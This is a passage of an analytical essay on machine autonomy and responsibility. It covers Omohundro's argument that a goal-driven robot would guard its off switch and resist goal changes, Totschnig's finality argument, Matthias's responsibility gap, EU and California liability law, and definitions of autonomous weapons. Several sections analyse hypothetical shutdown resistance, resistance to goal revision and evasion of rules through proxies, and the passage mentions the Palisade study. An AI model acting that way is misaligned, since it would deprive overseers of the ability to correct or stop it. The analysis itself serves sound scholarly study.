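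Omohundro could accept all of this, because his first premise is that the robot has the goal its makers gave it, and he argues that the problem arises from that goal. Johnson and Verdicchio also don't consider that the designer may not have known the robot would resist, because she asked for wins and didn't think about the switch. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, quotes Wiener's advice of 1960 to be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He also mentions the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold and then could not eat. Knowing that the wish was entirely his own would not have solved Midas's problem.

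The chain also leads back to a person more directly for some goals than for others. Somebody decided that the robot should win games, but its goal of guarding its switch arises without anyone deciding on it, because the robot can't win if it is switched off. In the terms of Samuel's slogan, this instrumental goal was "put in" only in the sense that someone put in everything it follows from.

Johnson and Verdicchio's point means the designer has a duty to think about the off switch before she builds the robot, but it doesn't show that the robot won't resist being switched off.

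### Unknown forms of computation

Johnson and Verdicchio say Omohundro's robot would need "computational forms of a radically different kind" from those that exist. They call the possibility of such forms unknown, neither probable nor improbable. That gives no reason to be confident in their forecast that such robots would stay impossible for the foreseeable future.

It is also hard to see which part of the argument requires a new form of computation. Johnson and Verdicchio may well be right that a machine's choosing would need a radical breakthrough before it was comparable to human freedom, but the robot doesn't need human freedom. A pocket calculator can work out that 0.9 × 100 − 5 is more than 0. No machine in 2017 could do the rest of the job, which is to form a usable picture of an unfamiliar room, recognise the switch and what it does, and think of a way to protect it. Johnson and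 Verdicchio had good grounds for saying that nobody then knew how to close this very large gap in ability, and for complaining that Omohundro passed over it.

The models in the Palisade study found actions outside the game without any radically new kind of computation. They ran on conventional digital computers, and their makers produced them by training neural networks, a technique much older than 2017. They still aren't equivalent to Omohundro's robot, which also keeps one goal for its whole existence and judges everything by it.

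### Does anything maximise a fixed utility?

The second premise, that the robot always takes the action with the highest expected utility, may be the most doubtful of the five. Omohundro defends it with a theorem from economics. He argues that an agent that does not behave as if it were maximising expected utility can be exploited, so that it loses resources and gets nothing for them.

He illustrates this with someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. If each journey costs $100 and she always moves to the city she prefers, after three journeys she is back where she started and $300 poorer. Competition tends to remove habits like this from businesses, and natural selection tends to remove them from animals, but only where a rival is already exploiting them. Omohundro argues that a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself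 would go further and remove every such weakness that was worth the effort.

The argument supports consistency, but it doesn't determine what a consistent machine would value. A robot that ranks obeying the person at the switch above any number of wins has no circular preferences, so nobody could drain its bank account through a cycle of trades. To establish that machines will resist, the theorem therefore needs the first and fifth premises, which describe a particular and rather careless choice of goal.

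In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), Louise Dennis, a computer scientist then at the University of Liverpool, doubts that AI systems will be pure maximisers. Dennis points out that in some branches of AI, a goal is a state of affairs that a system either has or hasn't brought about. A machine with such a goal would aim to make enough paper clips, not as many as possible. Suppose the chess robot's goal is to win ten games. After the tenth win, it loses nothing if someone switches it off. After the ninth, it still has a reason to resist, though it has much less at stake than a robot that always gains from another win. It might also resist after the tenth if it wasn't certain that it had counted correctly.

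Dennis gives other reasons why a system may not simply select the highest score:

- It may have too little time or memory to find the best action, and so take one that is good enough.
- It may prefer a safe option to a risky one with a higher average.
- It may follow a logical rule that puts every permitted action ahead of every forbidden one, whatever the scores.

Having the robot settle for the first good-enough action it finds makes it harder to predict but not safe, because that action might be blocking the switch. Caution doesn't help much with the original numbers either. A cautious robot would have to turn down a nine-in-ten chance of 95 more wins to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing five. The rule is much more promising. If "never interfere with the switch" takes priority over all scores, the robot won't block the switch whether doing so would gain it 85 wins or 85,000. A fixed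 penalty for blocking, by contrast, fails once enough wins are at stake.

Omohundro anticipated something like this when discussing rules against self-modification. He argued that an intelligent system treats a barrier as a problem to solve. If it is forbidden to change its own code, it might build another program that does the forbidden computation. Similarly, a robot that is forbidden to touch its switch could ask a bystander to guard it. His argument is strongest against rules that restrict the machine's actions without changing its goal. It is weaker against a rule built into how the machine ranks its options, provided that someone can define "interfere" broadly enough, which is difficult.

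In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called the arguments of Omohundro and others intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to put them in mathematical form. Omohundro welcomed their model as a start towards the rigorous science he thought the subject needed. A formal model can show precisely which assumptions lead to resistance, but people have to examine a particular machine to find out whether it meets them.

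### A robot that cannot question its goal

Wheeler begins his chapter on autonomy with a machine that many people fear, a superintelligence whose "self-generated goals and interests" differ radically from those of humankind. His guiding intuition is that this threat arises only when a machine is a fully autonomous agent with a life-plan of its own. He hopes that knowing what full autonomy requires will help people decide how worried to be.

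Omohundro's robot is a counterexample, at least if the intuition is meant to cover every machine that might take control from people. It has no life-plan. Other people gave it its goal, and it never evaluates whether winning at chess is worth a human life, because its only standard is the number of wins. In Kant's terms the robot is heteronomous, because its law comes from outside itself. In Frankfurt's terms it is a wanton, because it can work out how to reach its goal but is indifferent to what the goal is. A person who set out to win at chess by any means would be alarming for the same reason, but she might reconsider, which the robot has no capacity to do.

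Wheeler could reply that he was discussing machines that generate their own goals, which requires a fair amount of autonomy. This saves the premise by making it nearly true by definition. But the premise is then no longer reassuring, because a machine that falls short of full autonomy might be just as dangerous for a different reason. Wheeler accepts that less autonomous machines, such as weapons and cars, raise serious worries. At the end of his chapter, he speculates that full autonomy might reduce harm, because a machine that understood how its actions affect sentient beings, and could change its plans accordingly, would be less likely to hurt them unknowingly. He adds that its life-plan would have to come from empathy for humankind and not from "psychopathic tendencies", and that some people doubt this is possible.

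Johnson and Verdicchio seem to conflate the two kinds of danger in their account of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They describe an AI that escapes human control by "acquiring new goals without any direction from its original designers". In Bostrom's best-known example, however, a superintelligence given the goal of making paper clips keeps making them until it has used up the universe. The only new goals it acquires are instrumental ones that serve the goal people gave it.

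### Could a machine revise its final goal?

Omohundro expects the robot to resist changes to its goal as well as being switched off. Suppose its owners want to alter it so that it values checkers too, and it predicts that it would then win 50 games of chess and 60 of checkers. The altered robot would score this future at 110, but the current robot counts only chess, so it compares 50 wins with 100 and resists. If the owners threaten to switch it off unless it accepts, it compares 50 with what it could expect from blocking the switch, which is 85 with the original numbers. If its chance of blocking the switch falls below 55 per cent, it does better to accept the change. Omohundro similarly says that defeated military systems would rather give up some of their goals than be destroyed.

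The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig calls this the *finality argument*. According to this argument, a rational agent will never change its final goal, because it judges every action by that goal and changing the goal would make it harder to achieve. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) rejects this argument as applied to any machine with general intelligence, meaning one that develops an understanding of the whole world, including itself. He doesn't claim that anyone could build such a machine today.

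He begins with two objections that he thinks are inconclusive. The first is that people change their deepest aims, so perhaps machines could too. Defenders of the finality argument answer that evolution left people with a jumble of competing motives and no final goal to change. The second is that pursuing one goal for ever without reconsidering it seems stupid. The defenders answer that this is a human judgement, which a machine need not share.

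Totschnig's own case has two parts, and the first concerns what a goal means. A machine understands its goal in terms of its picture of the world, so the goal can shift as the picture improves. He borrows Steve Petersen's example of a machine that makes paper clips until it has used up all the paper and all the people who might want to clip it. A bent piece of wire might then no longer count as a paper clip, and a machine that concluded this would have a reason to stop well before that point. Technical definitions don't remove the problem, because they rest on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Someone given an old instruction about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed in, would have to decide what the instruction's author would have wanted if he had known better. The chess robot would face similar questions. Its goal is to beat good players, so it would have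 to work out whether a terrified opponent, or a copy of itself, counts as one.

The second part, which Totschnig considers incontrovertible, concerns whether the goal is valid. A machine with general understanding would know what goals are, and that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it and is otherwise "irrelevant and moot". So it would adopt the goals that seemed valid in light of the values it recognised, not just any goal people gave it. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or an individual's will, but Totschnig expects the machine to revise its original goal whichever view is correct.

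The first part shows persuasively that nobody can fix a goal for good by writing it down carefully. The second is less secure than Totschnig thinks, because it is possible to understand a standard without being governed by it. An atheist can know exactly what a religion requires and feel no obligation to do it. A robot could likewise contain an accurate account of why goals need justification, and the information that its own goal has none, and still select actions by the number of wins they lead to. Totschnig needs to explain why the robot would start selecting actions based on that account instead. General intelligence might make this happen, but he assumes this more than he shows it.

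In a reply to Totschnig, Dennis agrees, though by a different argument, that AI systems may well change their utility functions, partly because no machine can have a perfect model of reality. A machine that avoided every action it predicted would alter its goal could still alter it by accident. She disagrees that a machine must be able to change its final goal to count as fully autonomous. A machine that served humanity by taking up and dropping lesser projects, such as making paper clips, would look autonomous to most people even if its final goal never changed. She adds that if people could specify a machine's values accurately and make them permanent, it might be both fully autonomous and friendly.

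Totschnig concludes that the fear of a paper-clip machine is unfounded, which he calls good news, and that the hope of keeping a superhuman machine under control is also unfounded, which he calls bad news. The first conclusion is too strong. He argued that a general AI "may very well" come to change its goal, so it may not, or it may do so after it has already done a lot of damage. His argument also doesn't apply to machines without general intelligence, which could still be capable enough to cause harm.

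Bostrom and Yudkowsky warn against picturing AI as human, while Totschnig says that they picture future AI as one of today's programs, which blindly carries out its task. The Swedish philosopher Pär Segerdahl (2022), writing about Totschnig's article, suspects that both sides make the same mistake. He suggests that projecting human self-images onto future AI has become "a norm that governs the discussion", so that people argue over which image to project and seldom over whether to project one.

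If Totschnig is right about some future machine, Johnson and Verdicchio's diagnosis would not fit the people who fear it, because they would be correct to think that it decides for itself what to pursue. The machine's freedom to revise its goal would not make it easier to switch off. If it gave up chess for astronomy, it still couldn't study the stars once switched off, so it would let someone switch it off only if its new values gave it a reason to.

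## The robot dog that injures a child, and who answers for it

In 1999, Sony began selling AIBO, a robot dog that could learn. It was a toy for children and a substitute pet for people in small apartments. Andreas Matthias, of the University of Kassel in Germany, used it in *The responsibility gap* (2004) to argue that when a learning machine hurts someone, it may be unfair to hold anybody responsible.

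Matthias imagined a more advanced version of the robot dog AIBO that could change its walk to improve its performance. It learns by experimenting that galloping makes its battery last longer. While galloping around the apartment, it collides with a small child and injures him. Matthias asked whether the manufacturer was responsible, or the parents who switched the dog on, or whether the injury was an "unforeseeable development" for which nobody could justly be held responsible.

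### The argument from control

Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To be in control, a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the user by telling her what to expect. A candle has no written manual, but people know how it should behave. If someone burns down her house with a candle that works normally, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects that.

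Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement:

1. A person is responsible for a machine's behaviour only if she has enough control over it, and she lacks control over what she cannot predict.
2. A machine that keeps learning after its sale changes the rules by which it acts.
3. Its manufacturer therefore can't predict what it will do in a given situation, and no manual can tell its owner.
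4. So it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for what it does.

He calls the result a responsibility gap. He doesn't expect people to give up learning machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work, so he thinks morality and law must find a way to deal with the gap.

Another of his examples is an elevator system that learns where people are waiting. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, it might learn to leave idle elevators there, and afterwards it would have to learn to stop. It learns by trial and error, so it can't avoid making errors. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

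Matthias considers the reply that manufacturers can predict such machines statistically. They might know, for instance, that 97 per cent of elevators run close to their best possible performance. He dismisses this in a footnote, because a statistic doesn't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But people are often responsible for risks that they know only as statistics. A company that knows one in a thousand of its heaters will catch fire is to blame for selling them, even though it can't tell which one it will be.

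### An unpredictable gallop and a foreseeable collision

Johnson and Verdicchio answer that the designers gave the dog the goal of saving battery power and the ability to gallop, so they should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. They think Matthias has hidden the human actions and omissions needed to produce a dangerous AIBO. They quote him as asserting that the gallop was unforeseeable, but in that passage he only raises the possibility, though his general argument commits him to a claim close to the one they attribute to him.

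The designers gave the dog legs and a way of trying out different movements, and it found the gallop itself. But Matthias's own evidence counts against his argument here. He cites experiments, published in 1999, in which AIBO learned new ways of moving, for example when its built-in step didn't suit deep Persian carpets. An engineer who knew about these experiments could expect that a dog free to change its walk might find a faster one.

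The disagreement becomes easier to settle once one separates a particular act from a type of harm. Nobody could have predicted that the dog would gallop into this child on this afternoon. Anyone who designs a moving toy for homes with children can predict that it will sometimes run into a child. Matthias's other examples divide in the same way, although the precautions below are not his:

| Machine | What nobody could predict | What its makers could expect | A possible precaution |
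|---|---|---|---|
| Robot dog | This collision | Some collisions with children | Limit its speed |
| Elevator system | This executive's long wait | Some long waits | Send an elevator to anyone who has waited five minutes |
| Program that diagnoses lung cancer | Which healthy patients it would misdiagnose | Some false alarms, which its makers preferred to missed cancers | Tell patients that the result is provisional |
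| Mars vehicle that learns which ground is safe | Which hole it would fall into | Some misjudged ground | Avoid ground unlike any it has crossed |

Obstacle avoidance alone might not have protected the child. Suppose the dog detects him half a metre away, takes 0.3 seconds to react, and then slows by 1 metre per second every second. At a speed of *v* metres per second, it needs 0.3*v* + *v*²/2 metres to stop. Walking at 0.2 metres per second, it stops within 8 centimetres. Galloping at 1 metre per second, it needs 80 centimetres, so it hits him. A designer who had tested the dog only at a walk would think it was safe. If she had limited its speed to 0.7 metres per second, it would have stopped within 46 centimetres, whatever gait it had learned. She could have set that limit without foreseeing the gallop, as long as she knew that the program could change the dog's speed.

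Matthias concedes in another footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling its elevators without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point", but it is central to the case of the dog. The child's parents have a legitimate complaint against the company for selling them a toy that could learn to run faster than it could safely stop.

Johnson and Verdicchio's answer doesn't cover every case. Suppose the makers limit the dog's speed, test it thoroughly and warn buyers about collisions. The dog then learns that its battery works better when warm, starts leaning against a radiator, and after some months loosens a valve and floods the apartment below. If no competent engineer would have thought of this, it seems unfair to blame the designers. The makers did know that the dog might learn things they hadn't thought of, which is a reason to test it for longer and restrict what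 it can do. But no amount of testing would rule out every such accident.

Accidents that are nobody's fault are not new, though, and they can happen without machine learning. In Matthias's example, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars and loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. Society bears the cost. Learning machines may make such accidents more common, which is a good reason to decide in advance who will pay for them.

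Someone may have to pay for harm without being to blame for it, but Matthias deliberately treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. The neighbours need their ceiling repaired whether or not anybody deserves blame for the flood. Johnson and Verdicchio write that the people who release a harmful robot "will be responsible for the consequences". This is quite reasonable if it means that they should pay, but too harsh if it means that they are always to blame. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, accept that people can predict and explain a learning robot's behaviour only to a limited extent, and write of "shaping" policies for ascribing responsibility. On that approach, lawmakers have to take the limits of prediction into account, but those limits don't by themselves determine who should pay.

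### How a machine could take the blame

People can sometimes pass on responsibility by handing a task to somebody else. A post on the blog of the Frankfurt School, a German business school, gives the example of Smith, who hires Jones to do the yearly maintenance on his car. If Jones doesn't do it and a fault goes unnoticed, Jones is morally responsible and Smith is not. In another example, Jackson orders a dog to destroy his neighbour's furniture and supervises while it does so. The fact that the dog does all the damage doesn't excuse Jackson.

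The post explains the difference by distinguishing strong autonomy, the ability to choose one's own objectives, from weak autonomy, the ability to choose the means to objectives that come from elsewhere. Only an agent with strong autonomy can take responsibility away from someone else. Matthias's robot dog has weak autonomy at most. It found its own way to save its battery, but people decided that it should improve its performance.

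A company that called its product autonomous in the engineers' sense, and let a court understand the word in the human sense, would be presenting Jackson's dog as if it were Jones. Suppose a court awards the injured child €100,000, and each party pays only its own share. If the manufacturer is 80 per cent at fault and the parents 20 per cent, the manufacturer pays €80,000. If the court instead accepts that the robot acted of its own accord and assigns it half the fault, leaving 40 per cent for the manufacturer and 10 per cent for the parents, the manufacturer pays only €40,000. The robot has no money to pay its €50,000 share, so the child receives half the award.

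In *The Language Labyrinth*, Rehak (2021) argues that so-called autonomous systems are not autonomous, because they depend on people to program, train, repair and refuel them, and that nobody should attribute responsibility to them. He is right that the robot dog isn't responsible, but its dependence on people doesn't show this, since an employee also depends on others for training and pay and can still be at fault. A better reason, which Rehak also mentions, is that such a system can't reflect on what it is doing and decide to stop.

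Changing the vocabulary wouldn't refute Matthias's argument either. He excuses the manufacturer because it couldn't predict the dog's behaviour, and he never claims that the dog has free will. A company could make the same defence in court without using the word "autonomous". Anyone who wants to hold the company responsible therefore has to answer two excuses, one based on the machine's independence and the other on its unpredictability.

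### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution asking the European Commission to propose legislation. The resolution defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to make decisions and carry them out in the outside world, independently of external control or influence. It described this autonomy as "of a purely technological nature" and said its degree depends on how sophisticated designers have made the robot's interaction with its surroundings. This is close to the distinction that Johnson and Verdicchio wanted people to draw.

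The definition still had problems. *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a post on Utrecht University's RENFORCE Blog, asks how anyone could tell whether a computer is "taking decisions". One could say that even the Game of Life, a program that follows simple rules, does so. The post also asks how a robot could be free of external influence when somebody had to build it.

Parliament then concluded that if a robot can take autonomous decisions, the traditional rules won't identify who should pay for the damage. Its definition doesn't support this, because a robot can work without human intervention and still have an identifiable manufacturer. Learning makes it harder to prove that the manufacturer was at fault, but that doesn't mean nobody is responsible. Parliament itself noted that the law already covered harm that a manufacturer, owner or user could have foreseen and avoided, and that these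 people might also face strict liability, which doesn't require fault.

The resolution asked the Commission to consider several solutions, including compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a compensation fund. One option was to give the most sophisticated robots a legal status "in the long run" as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament wrote that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human. It also thought that the more autonomous a robot was, and the longer its training, the more responsibility its trainer should bear. This is hard to reconcile with treating robots as electronic persons, because it gives a human more responsibility when a robot is more autonomous.

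A company can own property, sign contracts and be sued, though nobody thinks it has feelings. Legal personality doesn't imply a mind, so Parliament's idea wasn't simply a case of mistaking a robot for a human being. The comparison with companies is still worrying because, as Gizmodo Australia pointed out, a company's legal personality protects its owners and employees from liability, and a robot's might do the same for its manufacturer.

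In 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, wrote an open letter to the Commission against the proposal. More than 150 experts had signed it by April and 257 by early June, according to RENFORCE Blog and Cuddy's *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (2018). The signatories called electronic personality "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and complained that science fiction and sensational press announcements had distorted Parliament's view of robots. The resolution begins with references to Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* reports that they also accused Parliament of a superficial understanding of robots' unpredictability.

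The signatories argued that neither of the existing models of legal personality would work. If a robot had the status of a human being, it might acquire human rights, which they thought would conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights. If it had the status of a company, the letter said in a passage quoted by UP' Magazine, it would need human beings behind it to represent and direct it. The argument about rights is not very strong, since Parliament proposed only that robots should pay for damage, and lawmakers could have created a status that did nothing else. The objection about companies is better, but a robot could presumably have a human trustee. MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018) highlighted the most serious objection, that personhood would let manufacturers avoid liability. A robot can pay only from money that people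 set aside for it. If its fund holds €50,000 and the child's treatment costs €200,000, somebody has to pay the other €150,000, and the proposal did not make clear that the manufacturer would.

The Commission never proposed electronic persons, and Parliament itself abandoned the idea in October 2020. In a resolution on civil liability for AI, it stated that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. This reasoning is close to Johnson and Verdicchio's.

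### "Varying levels of autonomy" and defective products

The EU kept the word "autonomy" when it passed its main law on AI, the AI Act, in 2024. The Act defines an AI system partly as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". An introductory passage defines this as some independence from human involvement and some ability to work without human intervention, which is one part of the engineers' definition.

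Lawmakers sometimes choose less modest definitions. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, surveyed AI researchers and examined policy documents. The researchers favoured definitions based on what a system does, while the policy documents tended to compare machines with human thought and behaviour. Krafft and colleagues warned that human-based definitions best fit hypothetical future machines, and so could draw regulators' attention away from systems already in use. Their examples of definitions based on what a system does included an earlier one from the European Commission, which mentioned "some degree of autonomy".

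The AI Act mostly sets out what companies must do before and after they put a system on the market, and doesn't determine who compensates an injured child. The revised Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, covers compensation. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it will apply to products that reach the market after that date. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

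Under the revised directive, the child's family would have to show that he was injured, that the dog was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. They would not have to show that anyone was careless or could have predicted the gallop. The directive treats software as a product, and courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume that the product was defective. The directive's introduction states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes.

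That is almost the reverse of Matthias's conclusion, because the dog's ability to surprise its makers becomes a reason for them to pay. Manufacturers do keep one defence that resembles his reasoning. In countries that allow it, they can escape liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This might help the makers of the dog that loosened the radiator valve, but it would hardly help the makers of the galloping one, because existing knowledge was enough to show that a fast toy can hit a child.

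### California bars one excuse

California took a more direct approach with Assembly Bill 316. According to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), the state Assembly gave it final approval by 78 votes to 0, and it became law in October 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of Maggy Krell, who introduced the bill, mentions cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide". These cases resemble the robot dog's. A chatbot's developers can expect distressed teenagers to use it, even though they can't predict exactly what it will write to them.

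The new law, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the person suing. These defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow and reports that some AI developers had tried this defence. Like the AI Act, the law describes AI as varying in its level of autonomy, so it recognises that machines can be autonomous in the engineers' sense but doesn't let defendants use this as an excuse.

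California law generally holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill. Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether somebody else was at fault, so the bill doesn't make companies pay for everything their machines do.

If the robot dog injured the child in California, AB 316 would bar its manufacturer from arguing in its defense that the dog had started galloping on its own. The manufacturer could still argue that the parents had ignored a warning, or that no reasonable designer would have foreseen the accident. The court would have to judge whether the accident was foreseeable, and the manufacturer's case on that point would probably be weak if it had sold families with small children a toy that could change its own speed.

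## Autonomous weapons and the drone said to have killed its operator

Unlike the robot dog, a weapon is meant to hurt people, and its makers have to decide how much of the choice of targets to leave to the machine. Armed forces call a weapon autonomous when it does much of the choosing, but an American and a British definition drew the line in such different places that the same weapon could be autonomous under the American definition and only automated under the British one.

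### The American definition

According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. A weapon that would attack without further input from its operator counts as autonomous even if she is watching and can call off the attack.

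A quotation in *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* shows that the 2012 version of the directive had "human operator" where the 2023 version has only "operator". The change makes little difference, though it looks ominous, because the new version's glossary defines an operator as a person.

A weapon is semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if its users intend it to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, but it must be a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than every tank of a certain model.

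Because of that detail, the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is autonomous by the American definition, though it learns nothing and follows quite simple rules. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then crashes into it. The Harpy's crew launch it towards a place where they expect enemy air-defence radars. When it detects a radar signal of the right kind, it dives at the source. The crew choose the area and the type of target, but not the particular radar, which may not even be switched on when they launch.

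The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon refers to its intended use, so examining a weapon's parts is not always enough to classify it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously, but that armed forces field them as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. A commander could presumably make such a weapon autonomous by changing an order, without re-engineering it. These weapons are a strong example of Johnson and Verdicchio's point that a machine's character can depend on the people around it.

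The American wording may not last. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS also proposes extending the definition beyond the munition by treating the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

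### The older British definition

The British Ministry of Defence set a much higher standard. Its 2017 doctrine, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The system would use this understanding and what it perceived to work out how to achieve the result its commander wanted. The system's overall activity would be predictable, but its individual actions might not be.

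Officers rely on this kind of understanding in their subordinates. A captain ordered to capture a bridge so that supply trucks can cross it will not blow it up to get rid of the defenders, even if nobody told her to leave it standing. The Harpy lacks this understanding. If the enemy puts a radar on the roof of a hospital, the Harpy cannot recognise that its commander would rather it stayed away.

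It also fails the predictability part, although less obviously. As with the trading agent, people may be unable to predict its target only because they lack data, in this case about which radars will be transmitting. The British doctrine called such a system automated.

The table applies both definitions, and a third from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), to several weapons. Most of the verdicts are inferences from the definitions' wording, not official rulings.

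| Weapon | US directive (2023) | British doctrine (2017) | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on one tank an operator selected | Semi-autonomous | Automated | Not autonomous |
| Sentry gun that detects intruders but waits for a person to fire | Semi-autonomous | Automated | Not autonomous |
| Land mine | Outside the directive | Automated | Autonomous, in a rudimentary way |
| Harpy | Autonomous | Automated | Autonomous |
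| Imaginary aircraft that understands its orders and picks its own targets | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |

The ICRC, which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Its 2021 position explained that a person activates the weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something matching a general "target profile". The user therefore doesn't choose the specific target, and may not know what it is or exactly when and where the strike will happen. This definition is close to the American one but puts more emphasis on what the user doesn't know.

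Even the British definition falls well short of human autonomy in Kant's sense. A machine that understood its commander's intent would still be serving someone else's purpose, and the definition didn't require it to be able to question the order. Still, no weapon met the definition. The same doctrine declared that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Under that definition, the promise ruled out only weapons that nobody knew how to build, and the ministry remained free to buy something like the Harpy. A rich meaning of "autonomous" could here make people feel safer than they should, if they took the promise to cover every weapon that picks its own targets, whereas Johnson and Verdicchio would expect it to frighten them.

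In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence said in *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* that the British government's definition was "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. The committee thought this limited Britain's part in international debates and made it harder for countries to agree on a definition. It recommended that a panel of military and AI experts bring the British definition into line within eight months. The government replied that it had no plans to change it.

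The ministry later moved away from the definition without adopting another for autonomous weapons. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A second Lords committee asked for an official definition in 2023, and the government again declined.

Regulating human involvement without defining "autonomy" has some merit. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) recommended roughly this in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, because they found the term vague and observed that a single weapon can be autonomous in some functions and not in others. The sentry gun in the table is based on one of their examples, a Samsung model that finds targets by itself but, by their description, can't move or fire by itself. However, "context-appropriate" involvement is vague too, and a government that won't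 define either the weapon or the involvement has promised very little.

### Fears that don't need a machine with a will

Wheeler worries about some machines, including weapons, even when they are not fully autonomous. Several serious objections to such weapons apply once people have handed over some control.

Perhaps the simplest fear about autonomous weapons is that one may attack the wrong target. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine security services using a program to spot threats. The program has learned from examples, and its users can't see how it reaches its results. It flags an unarmed man. If a person decides what to do, she can look at the video, see that he has no weapon and leave him alone. If the program controls a weapon that attacks whatever it flags, nobody checks the video. The weapon may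 also be out of radio range, so nobody could stop it even after noticing the mistake.

Wood and Rebera write that machines cannot "decide", "choose" or "act", and only execute processes. They still worry about autonomous weapons, which is good evidence that the worry doesn't come from mistaking the weapons for people.

Even a small error rate can cause a disaster. Suppose a drone examines 1,000 trucks, of which 10 are military. It recognises nine of the military trucks and mistakes one civilian truck in a hundred for a military one. It classifies about 99 per cent of the trucks correctly, but attacks nine military trucks and about ten civilian ones. If an operator studied each picture before the drone fired and caught eight of the ten mistakes, it would hit two civilian trucks. If she approved every picture as soon as it appeared, it would still hit about ten. Firlej and Taeihagh report that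 American diplomats have argued in UN discussions that someone who presses a button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike is exercising little judgement.

Wheeler mentions a story, which may be a legend, about a program that seemed to have learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. It had actually learned to tell cloudy skies from clear ones, because most of the enemy tanks in its training pictures stood under clouds. He also describes a better documented weakness, which Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in image-recognition networks. They changed pictures of cars so slightly that people could see no difference, and a network that had recognised the cars no longer did. Designers can add such pictures to the training data, but Wheeler suspects that the problem will reappear somewhere else, and an enemy has a strong reason to look for it.

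Another objection is that accountability is unclear, which is a military version of the responsibility gap that Matthias described. The US directive partly addresses this. People who order or operate any autonomous weapon must follow the law of war. Three senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this when the need is urgent. Weapons that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision are exempt from approval if they target only equipment. After a disaster, there will therefore usually be a record of who approved the weapon.

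The directive also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, rather than to the lowest possible level, which would mean never attacking. Somebody therefore has to accept in advance that a certain number of mistakes will happen. Officials who have agreed to an error rate can hardly say they didn't foresee this kind of accident, even if, as with the robot dog, nobody can predict the particular one.

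Other critics object that a machine insults the dignity of the people it kills, because it can't understand what a human life is worth. This objection relies on the distinction that Johnson and Verdicchio want people to draw. People would have less reason to object if they thought the drone weighed its victim's life as a conscientious soldier might. The objection's weakness is that an artillery shell doesn't understand the value of life either, and most people would say that the person who fires it is responsible for respecting the victim. Critics can answer that the gunner at least aimed at something, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon may never know whom it killed.

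### The open letter of 2015

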